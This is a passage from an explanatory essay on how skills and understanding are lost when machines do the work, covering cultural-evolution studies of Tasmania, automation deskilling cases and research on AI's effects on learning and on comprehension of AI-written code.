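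But nobody had measured a or b for any real tool, so the 7 and 8 are only illustrations, and a researcher who can choose them freely can explain almost any pattern of gains and losses. The model is also less alarming than it looks, because the maximum ratio rises only with the logarithm of the network's size. A network of 4,000 can sustain a skill with a ratio of up to 8.87, and the limit for a network of 800 is 7.26. So people could make up for losing four-fifths of the learners by making the skill about 18% easier to copy. Writing, measuring instruments and schools presumably make skills easier to copy by much more than that, which may be why a modern speciality can survive with a few hundred practitioners.

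### What the critics say

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the life they led. In his view, the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends less on population size than on the risks of their environment. People who will starve if they miss a seal have more reason to put work into a complicated harpoon.

Henrich had anticipated arguments of this kind by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. The people there lived on similar food in a similar but colder climate, and had bows, nets, sewn clothing and proper canoes. Making one kind of bone-tipped arrow took them fourteen steps and seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in contact with larger groups to the north, as his model requires. One comparison can't settle the matter, but this one makes it hard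 to blame the cold for the Tasmanians' loss of techniques.

The archaeology is also uncertain. Henrich says the Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed" the missing tools, and a tool they never had is no evidence of forgetting. He reports that another researcher suggested the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished much. He replies that seal bones continue in the later layers and fish bones don't, and that his model doesn't depend on fishing. Some of the losses may also be a single change. If people used the bone tools to sew warm clothing, as some archaeologists believe, they had little reason to make the tools once they stopped wearing it.

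Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticise the model itself. They say there is no good evidence that any ancient population learned by copying its single best member, and that children in small societies mostly learn from their parents. In their simulations, the link between population size and skill vanishes when children copy only their parents or when everyone copies the most common behaviour. They add that people who lose their best teachers can practise more. A village whose nets once caught 100 fish a day and now catch 90 may also well keep using them, especially if it has fewer people to feed.

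Henrich, Boyd and seven colleagues replied in the same year with *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. It cites studies in which young foragers learn first from their parents and then from anyone who is noticeably better, such as a great hunter. Henrich's original paper had already allowed for this. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and otherwise copy their parents, the whole formula is multiplied by p. Skills then change more slowly, but the number of learners needed stays the same. The critics' simulation is the special case in which p is zero.

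That answers the objection only in part. The formula gives no change when p is zero. This implies that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents, although they lose a good deal when they copy an expert. If copying parents also loses some skill, the society will need more learners than Henrich calculated.

The two sides also disagree about the evidence from other societies. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies that found no link between a group's population and the complexity of its tools. Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted only the people in each group, when they should have counted everyone who exchanged ideas, including neighbours. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since nobody can easily count the people who exchanged ideas thousands of years ago.

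They also cite laboratory experiments. In one, published by Maxime Derex and colleagues in 2013, groups of two to sixteen people designed arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at keeping the complicated net. Such experiments show that the mechanism can work, but not that it operated in Tasmania, and the reply left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. The general idea seems sound and fits Blow's worry about game engines, but Tasmania is too uncertain to be the main evidence for it.

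### The wheel experiment

In Henrich's account, technology can improve even if learners don't know why anything works, as long as they recognise who is best and copy that person. In 2019, Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this with a real object in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*.

In the experiment, French students had to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. A wheel speeds up more easily if the weights are near the hub, and it gets a better start if they are placed unevenly, so that its centre of mass begins high and slightly forward. Each student had five attempts and then passed the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next student in a chain of five.

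The wheels were nearly a fifth faster by the end of the chains. The researchers also tested the students' understanding by showing them pairs of wheels and asking which would be faster. The last students in the chains did no better on this test than the first.

In a second version, students could also write a theory for their successor, but this did not help much. The theories usually covered only one of the two principles, and students who received such a theory tended to concentrate on that principle and neglect the other. As with the acid theory of scurvy, a partial explanation led people to stop looking at something that mattered.

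François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), but found that understanding improved along with the wheel. So Derex and his colleagues seem to have shown that improvement without understanding can happen, not that it usually does. In the same year Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood studied the Hadza, who hunt with bows in Tanzania, and found that the hunters understood some of the mechanics of their bows but not all. Partial understanding of this kind is probably normal in traditional crafts.

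The experiment also made trial and error easy. The track never changed, a bad wheel did no harm, and the students learned the result within seconds. People who process bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide, lack these advantages. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, and then leave part of it for two days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but enough poison would remain to cause damage over several years. A woman who skipped the tedious steps would therefore think she had found an improvement.

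The Tukanoans can stay safe by doing what their mothers did, without knowing any chemistry. But Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa without the full procedure for processing it. Some communities there have worked out good methods of their own, but others still suffer outbreaks of paralysis, particularly when drought or war makes people hurry the processing.

### Intellectual debt

In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain gives the name "intellectual debt" to the habit of using things that work before anybody can explain them. This is common in medicine. Chemists at Bayer made aspirin in a usable form in 1897, but nobody could explain how it worked until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making certain substances involved in pain and fever. It would have been absurd to keep aspirin from patients until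 then.

Knowing that something works can be useful before anyone knows why, and people often find the explanation later, as Vane did. Zittrain worries that machine learning lets people accumulate unexplained answers much faster. The owners of a model such as the bank's fraud detector can test it on past cases, but without a theory of why its answers are right, they can't easily tell which new cases it will get wrong. For example, researchers have made a model misidentify images by altering them in ways a person would hardly notice.

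He also thinks debts become more dangerous in combination. If doctors don't know how drugs work, they can only find out whether two of them are safe together by trying them. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. A theory of how each drug acts would let doctors rule out most combinations without a trial. The same problem arises when models take one another's output as input, and their owners may not know the models are connected.

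Zittrain's third concern is that people will lose interest in paying for explanations. If a model predicts well enough, a company has little reason to fund the slower research that would explain its predictions, and universities may shift towards the work that still gets funded. This concern is more speculative. Scientists have often used an unexplained success as a starting point, and a model's surprising prediction gives them something new to explain.

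The comparison with debt is misleading in one respect, because a borrower usually knows how much he owes and when he has to pay. The makers of Fogbank did not know that they depended on an impurity, and the navy thought it already had an explanation for its lemon juice. As with Naur's dead programs, the lack of understanding causes no trouble until something changes, and often nothing does.

### When know-how is enough

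Know-how can therefore sustain a technology for a very long time, and even improve it, if enough people keep practising and the ingredients, surroundings and purpose stay much the same. When one of those conditions changes, people who understand why the technology works have a better chance of seeing what else must change, or at least of recognising which substitutions are risky.

People can sometimes manage without understanding a technique, like the baker in the mountains, when a failed attempt does little harm and is soon obvious. But scurvy takes weeks or months to appear, cassava poisoning can take years, and the United States no longer tests its warheads by exploding them. In such cases, relying on trial and error may do a great deal of harm before people learn anything, so they have the most to gain from finding out why a technique works while it still does.

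## What happens to people's skills when a machine does the thinking?

Traditional crafts last because people keep practising them. When a machine takes over a task, people stop practising it, and if the machine works well, they may not find out for years how much they have forgotten. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this should worry designers of industrial control systems.

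### What automation leaves for the operator

Designers who think human operators are slow and unreliable will automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate, and have to take over when the automatic control fails. Something is usually wrong with the plant by then, so operators need more skill than they did in the old job, even though they probably have less.

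An experienced operator can move the output of a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years watching a machine do this may turn back into a beginner. When he takes over and sees an odd reading, he can't easily tell whether it comes from a fault in the process or from his own clumsy correction. He also lacks a feel for what the process is currently doing. In plants that people ran by hand, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but in an emergency there is no time for that.

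Just watching the machine is hard too. Even highly motivated people can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. A manager can make the operator write the readings in a log, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. The control system may also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If the company bought the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether its decisions are right.

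Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. Later operators would never have had that experience, so a new system may look safer in its first twenty years than it will afterwards. Blow worried about game engines for much the same reason.

She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Written procedures are not enough, since they can't cover every fault and somebody has to deal with the ones they miss. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may need the most spending on training.

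Automation can erode operators' skills and still make a plant safer overall. Suppose a plant has 100 disturbances a year and a well-practised operator mishandles two of them. A control system then takes over 99, and the operator, now badly out of practice, has an even chance of mishandling the one that remains. He is 25 times as likely to mishandle any disturbance he faces, but the plant averages one mishap every two years instead of four. Commercial flying became much safer during the decades when airlines automated their cockpits. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Her argument matters most for processes that nobody can safely stop, such as flying an aircraft, and for failures so severe that even one is unacceptable.

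Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. Companies often promise that a person will supervise the agent, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that this person has to approve steps faster than she can properly read them, and after a while stops paying attention. They add that long use of AI weakens the abilities she needs to supervise it. The claim about attention is very plausible, while the claim about weakened abilities depends on experiments that vary a good deal in quality.

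### An accounting firm withdraws its software

People rarely see what happens when a firm switches off a machine its staff have relied on for years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues found a case by chance while interviewing accountants about automation in general, and reported it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). They described it again, with more interviews, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

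The firm, called AccComp in the study, had nearly 1,000 employees and did other companies' accounts. Among other tasks, it kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. Suppose a client buys a van for €30,000. Its accounts may spread the cost evenly over five years, at €6,000 a year, while the tax rules allow it to deduct €7,500 in the first year and different amounts later. Somebody has to record the difference for every asset and carry it forward each year. Otherwise, the accounts and the tax returns no longer reconcile, and after several years the cause is hard to trace. The Finnish rules are complicated, and the authorities give little practical advice on following them.

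AccComp used a specialised program for this work until 2015. The first article reports that the company used it for over a decade, the second for seven years, from 2008. An accountant typed in what an asset had cost and how to write it off, and the program calculated everything else. It also filled in a copy of the tax form and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. One accountant said she just pasted these answers into her replies.

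The program could also explain its calculations, and its maker ran training sessions. This is close to what Zuboff meant by informating. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one recalled tuning out during the firm's own training because the program would handle any change in the law. AccComp had made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but nobody checked whether they had learned anything.

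In 2015 managers decided to replace several systems with one that had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants asked for some, but could not say exactly what they needed. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically", one of them explained. The managers left out the function that allocated the yearly differences to the assets, which they considered a luxury. The employee who knew the rules best was unhappy with the decision and soon left.

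Nobody made the allocations. One accountant said the staff noticed only after a year, and the first article reports that two years of allocations were missing. In the second article, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatched balance sheets some months after the change. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures at all. When the head of the department asked an accountant where certain numbers in an old tax report had come from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

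To recover, AccComp's accountants compared their own results with those of the old program, which they could still open to look at past clients, and reverse-engineered its logic. They also copied its forms into spreadsheets, studied the tax rules, solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals. The firm sent them on courses, which were now compulsory. For the hardest problems it hired consultants from the old program's maker, who traced the missing differences and produced correct reports in time to avoid penalties. By the middle of 2017 the accountants were clearly improving.

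This is latent deskilling, a loss of skill that goes unnoticed as long as the automation works. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe it as a vicious circle. Relying on the program made people complacent, so they paid less attention and forgot more. The more they forgot, the harder the task seemed and the more they needed the program. Managers were caught in the same circle, because good results gave them no reason to insist on training.

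The evidence comes from one firm. For the first article, the researchers could find only three people who had used both the old system and the new one. The second draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, but most of them had little or nothing to do with fixed assets under the old program. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before 2015, so the researchers had to rely on people's memories. They also had no comparison with a similar firm that had kept its program. Even well-trained accountants would have had some of the same trouble, because the firm had taken away a tool and lost its expert at about the same time.

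The case is also less alarming than it first appears, because the program's maker still had the know-how that AccComp had lost and sold it back, and the records survived. A firm that saves labour for seven years or more and then has two bad years may still have gained overall, and one AccComp manager thought that margins in the business were too thin for anything but automation. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the lack of ability that remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system, and warns that skills do not come back by themselves. AccComp did regain its skills, but only through courses, consultants and a lot of unpleasant work.

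### Losing a skill, never learning it, and no longer needing it

One accountant at AccComp had handled fixed assets by hand before the program arrived but had since forgotten how. Another had started with the program and had never learned to do the work by hand. The first probably needed less work to catch up, since people usually relearn a subject faster than they learn it.

Other skills are no longer worth having. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention joined-up handwriting, which typing has largely replaced, and changing gears by hand. Keeping up such a skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful. AccComp's accountants still needed the skills they had forgotten, because they were legally responsible for tax reports that they couldn't check without them. If the law had made the program's maker responsible instead, it might have been reasonable for the accountants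 to forget them.

The remedy depends on which of the three has happened. An employer whose experts are out of practice can arrange practice. Staff who never learned need teachers from a generation that did. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) gives an example from surgery, based on research by Matthew Beane. When hospitals introduced surgical robots, the expert surgeon could control the operation from a console and needed less help from trainees, so the trainees got less practice. Some found other ways to learn.

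### Do experienced doctors get worse?

The best-known evidence that AI can make experts lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2021 four clinics in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Yao reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

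If the AI caused that drop, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would once have found them. The doctors were very experienced, so this was not a case of beginners failing to learn.

But the study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) write in *Brainrot* that the clinics randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI, but this is true only of the months after the system arrived. The drop is between the months before its arrival and the months after, and patients weren't randomly assigned to those periods. The patients may have differed, and the clinics did far more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. In that period they found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Since such systems usually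 raise detection rates, something else had probably changed.

Three months is also a short time to forget a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may just have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and looked less carefully when there were none. That would be bad for patients, but an inattentive doctor can recover much faster than one who has forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

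Evidence from a call centre points the other way. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied workers whose AI assistant suggested replies to customers. Yao notes that when the assistant broke down, these workers still dealt with customers faster than they had before they got it. Presumably they had learned good replies by reading so many of them. They still chose and sent the replies themselves, so they kept practising most of the job.

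### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less in the first place when they use AI. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, so neither had an obvious commercial reason to want a result that reflected badly on AI.

Researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and could read the instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

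The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%, according to the trade publication InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. The AI group was not significantly faster, mainly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

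Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find errors and check the code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
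| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI for explanations learned about as much as those who had no AI. Those who let the AI write the code learned much less, and those who let it find the errors learned least and were the slowest. Copying out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the scores.

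The groups are tiny, though, and the best result comes from two people. Participants also chose how they worked. A curious programmer is more likely to ask why the code works and might have done well on the quiz with any tool or none. So the table suggests how to use AI for learning, but only the comparison between the two halves of the experiment shows an effect of AI.

That comparison has limits too. The session took about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so nobody knows how much either group remembered a month later. The participants were told to finish as fast as they could for a fixed fee, and would probably never need Trio again. An employee who has to maintain the code next year has more reason to understand it. On the other hand, newer AI agents do the whole task without much conversation, so people who use them have fewer chances to learn by asking questions.

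### Pupils with a chatbot and pupils with a tutor

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher went over a topic in mathematics, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers. For the practice, the researchers assigned each class only its books and notes, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or a tutoring version that gave hints and was instructed not to reveal the answer.

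Yao reports that pupils using the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on the exam. Pupils using the tutor did even better on the practice problems, and about as well on the exam as pupils without AI. Many users of the ordinary chatbot had simply asked for the answer. They also didn't believe that they had learned less, so the loss went unnoticed even in a classroom, where the exam came within the hour.

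The design of the tool evidently mattered, but it is not clear which part. The ordinary chatbot ran on GPT-4 and got about half of the problems wrong. Bastani and colleagues had given the tutoring version the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot may therefore have learned less partly because they picked up its mistakes, which a better model would not make today. The tutoring version neither raised nor lowered exam results.

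In other experiments, people performed better with AI but returned to roughly their earlier level without it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found that AI helped less educated people catch up on a work task, but the gap was still there when everyone did a further exercise without AI. Emma Wiles and colleagues had almost 1,000 management consultants do unfamiliar data analysis, some of them with AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that the consultants with AI did the tasks better but were less able to answer technical questions about them. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while she has it on. This works well for someone who needs to analyse data once, but it becomes a problem if her employer concludes that she can now check other people's analyses.

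### Experiments in which AI helped people learn

Some recent results are more encouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates learned about a technical topic and wrote an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, enough to lift an average student above about 60% of the others. They were still ahead a week later, when nobody had AI. Students with average marks gained most. AI seems to have helped partly by saving students time on writing, which they spent on finding things out. Students may not benefit in the same way when writing is what they are supposed to learn.

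Professionals have gained too. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor (2025) registered a trial of a specialised AI tool that drafts and criticises patent claims, the sentences that define what an invention covers. According to the newsletter The Signal, 133 lawyers at 11 American firms took part for three months, and those who had used AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others on a later test without it. Yao adds that only the senior lawyers were clearly ahead. Junior lawyers who had used AI were no better on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. A senior lawyer can tell whether the AI's criticism of her draft is right and learn from it when it is, while a junior may just accept it.

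Chess players have trained with computers for decades. Yao cites a study by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, which found that such training raised ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer makes a good opponent, but players who train against one still have to choose their own moves, and tournament rules forbid them to bring it to a game.

Yao describes the difference as one between AI that complements practice and AI that substitutes for it. This fits most of the results, but it is easy to apply after the fact, because a researcher who finds that people learned nothing can always say that AI replaced their practice. Yao tried to avoid this problem in his own study of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first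 attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After the release of ChatGPT, ordinary users who showed these signs one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Programmers who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. Among recent entrants to one of these contests, those who shifted more towards these signs had better team scores, though this could be chance.

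The loss among ordinary users is small, and it may be partly an illusion, since careful people also solve more problems at the first attempt. The estimate could also be too low, because nobody supervises Codeforces contests and some heavy users of AI may owe part of their rating to AI.

### The MIT essay study

The study that got the most press attention is among the weakest. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025) asked 54 people to write short essays over several months. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third used neither. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity as they worked. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and after the first session most of them could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in.

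People can be expected to remember little of a text they didn't write, and weaker brain activity during an easier task is not a sign of damage. To find out whether the effect lasts, the researchers held a fourth session in which the ChatGPT users had to write without it. Only 18 people came back, about half of them former ChatGPT users. These former users still showed weaker brain connections than the people who had never used AI, but they were writing without help for the first time in the study, while the others had already done so three times.

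Kosmyna and colleagues asked journalists not to use words such as "brain rot" to describe their findings. Chalkidis and Søgaard nevertheless cite the study as evidence for what they call brainrot, and Mitchell and colleagues cite it, more cautiously, as a first sign that the harm to the brain may be measurable. Surveys in which frequent AI users report less critical thinking also add little, because people who dislike thinking hard may use AI most.

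### The comparison with calculators

People who are not worried often point to the pocket calculator, which on the whole did not ruin children's arithmetic as teachers had feared it would. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons were generally as good at sums on paper as other pupils, or better. Adults have since forgotten how to do long division, with no detectable harm. Nobody wants Prony's clerks or the books of logarithms back, and engineers who no longer had to look up numbers could spend the time designing bridges, as Whitehead would have recommended. A broken calculator also costs very little to replace. Many of the skills that AI takes over will probably be like long division, and people who insist on keeping all of them will waste a lot of time.

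The comparison works partly because people who use calculators have usually learned arithmetic first. Hembree and Dessart found an exception to their result in the fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten and still learning the basic methods. Chalkidis and Søgaard likewise claim only that calculators don't harm adults who already know how to do the sums. The programmers who were new to Trio and the pupils in Turkey were more like the fourth-graders, because they used AI for what they were trying to learn.

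It is also easy to check a calculator's answer roughly. Someone who multiplies 48 by 21 and gets 10,080 can see that the answer should be near 1,000, so she must have pressed a wrong key. To find a mistake in a contract or a program that an AI has written, she needs much of the knowledge it would take to write one. Even experts can miss these mistakes. In a study that Yao describes, both experienced and novice radiologists made more wrong diagnoses when an AI gave them incorrect advice than when they had no advice.

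AI makes fewer mistakes every year. If it becomes as reliable as a calculator at some task, people can safely forget how to do that task. Until then, Bainbridge's problem gets worse as mistakes get rarer, because people get less practice at catching them.

A calculator also leaves its user to decide what to calculate and what the answer means. AI can increasingly do that too, so someone who relies on it may lose both a skill and the judgement to recognise that she needs it, as happened to the accountants who could not list what their program did. Calculators also break one at a time, so an office worker whose calculator fails can borrow a neighbour's, but when AccComp switched off its program, every accountant in the department lost it on the same day.

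## Does anyone understand the software that AI writes?

When AccComp's accountants could no longer explain their own figures, they hired people from the company that made the program. A business that gets its code from an AI agent may have no such people to hire.

### How much code does AI write?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most careful recent count. As of May, the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code, which runs its products and systems. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experiments, which people often discard after one use. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

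Estimates of how much code AI writes depend heavily on the definition. In late 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code at the company, then added that this was true of many teams but not all. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide average was closer to 50% of merged lines.

AI was generating 75% of new code at Google by April 2026, according to Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described this code as "AI-generated & approved by engineers", which could mean that an engineer accepted a suggested end to a line or approved a whole new feature. Some engineers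 at Anthropic and OpenAI say AI writes all of their code, as Nolan reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026), but they are counting only their own work.

All of these figures measure who wrote the code, so an engineer who studied every line before approving it counts the same as one who glanced at the test results.

### How comprehension debt builds up

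Comprehension debt, which some researchers call cognitive debt, is the gap between what code does and what the people responsible for it can explain. It existed long before AI, since every programmer who quits adds to it, but writing code by hand limited it. To write the part of a payroll program that calculates sick pay, a programmer had to decide how to treat someone who falls ill on a public holiday. By making many such decisions, she formed what Naur called a theory of the program. She might have forgotten most of it a year later, but she had understood the code when she wrote it.

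An agent can write the same code, and tests that the code passes, without any person forming a theory of it. The agent may have considered public holidays too, but its reasons are usually lost when the session ends unless it writes them down.

*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) draws on 621 diaries by 207 students. Some students accepted code without knowing why it worked and got stuck when they later had to change it. However, one student pointed out that it was hard to fit ChatGPT's code into a larger project without understanding it. Agents also do the fitting, so their users no longer have that reason to understand the code.

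Professionals sometimes put off understanding on purpose. "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward", said a developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). When such code broke, some teams handed the bug back to the AI and ran the tests again, which can fix the program without anyone learning how it works. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of practitioners' own accounts, includes one from a writer who accepted new features without reading the code and ended up lost in their own projects. Such testimony shows that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people with nothing to complain about seldom write essays about it.

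### Sixty missing invoices

Suppose a wholesaler's computer numbers new orders in sequence. Every night an older program sends invoices for all orders numbered above the highest one it handled the night before. As business grows, giving out numbers one at a time becomes slow, and a manager asks an AI agent to speed up order-taking. The agent gives each of two servers its own block of a hundred numbers, so neither has to wait for the other. This is a standard technique, and it makes order-taking faster.

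On Monday server A uses order numbers 1001 to 1040, and server B uses 1101 to 1130. That night the invoicing program bills all 70 orders and records 1130 as the highest number. On Tuesday server A uses 1041 to 1100. That night the invoicing program starts at 1131, so it skips those 60 orders and nobody pays for them.

Every test passes. The order-taking tests check that no two orders share a number, and none do. The invoicing tests use a made-up list of orders numbered 1, 2 and 3, and the program bills all three. The invoicing program relied on later orders having higher numbers, but nobody had written this down, because it had always been true. The programmer who wrote it may have known this before she left. The manager didn't, and the engineer who approved the agent's change saw a sensible technique and passing tests. Customers who get goods without a bill don't always complain, so the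 firm may not find out until its accountant notices that money is missing.

A human programmer could easily have made the same mistake, and a good agent might have avoided it by checking every program that reads order numbers. But a programmer who had built the blocks herself would probably think of them as soon as she heard that the missing invoices ran from 1041 to 1100. If no one remembers how the new numbering works, the firm has to investigate from scratch.

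### Twice the output, with fewer people reading it

The best evidence from a real company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. The paper's main estimate, which allows for changes that affected everyone at the company, is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%.

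Developers reverted more changes than before, but output grew faster, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results suggest that AI did not fill the code with obvious faults. But developers don't revert a change until they know that it did harm, and the wholesaler's mistake could go unnoticed for months. The researchers admit that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

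Human review declined much more clearly. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. A reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add. But review is one of the main ways a second person gets to know a piece of code, so these figures matter more for comprehension debt than the steady rate of reverts.

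The decline is not universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People kept reviewing about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so these people may never have been keen on review.

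Much of the extra code doesn't seem to reach anyone who depends on it. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, summarises a study of more than 100,000 developers by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 180% includes unsupervised agents, whose effect on releases the economists did not calculate. Without those agents, coding activity still rose by 140%. More new apps also appeared in app stores, with no matching rise in downloads.

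Demirer and his colleagues blame human bottlenecks, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that people still check a good deal of code before releasing it, but it also gives companies a strong reason to check less. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company calculated that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Catching bugs automatically makes the software safer, but it doesn't teach anyone how the code works.

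### Can developers explain and repair it?

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this on 35 students, academics and professional programmers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chatbot, and read the description of a third task without doing it. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

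| Whose code it was | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking | False alarms, as a share of marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| New to the participant | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

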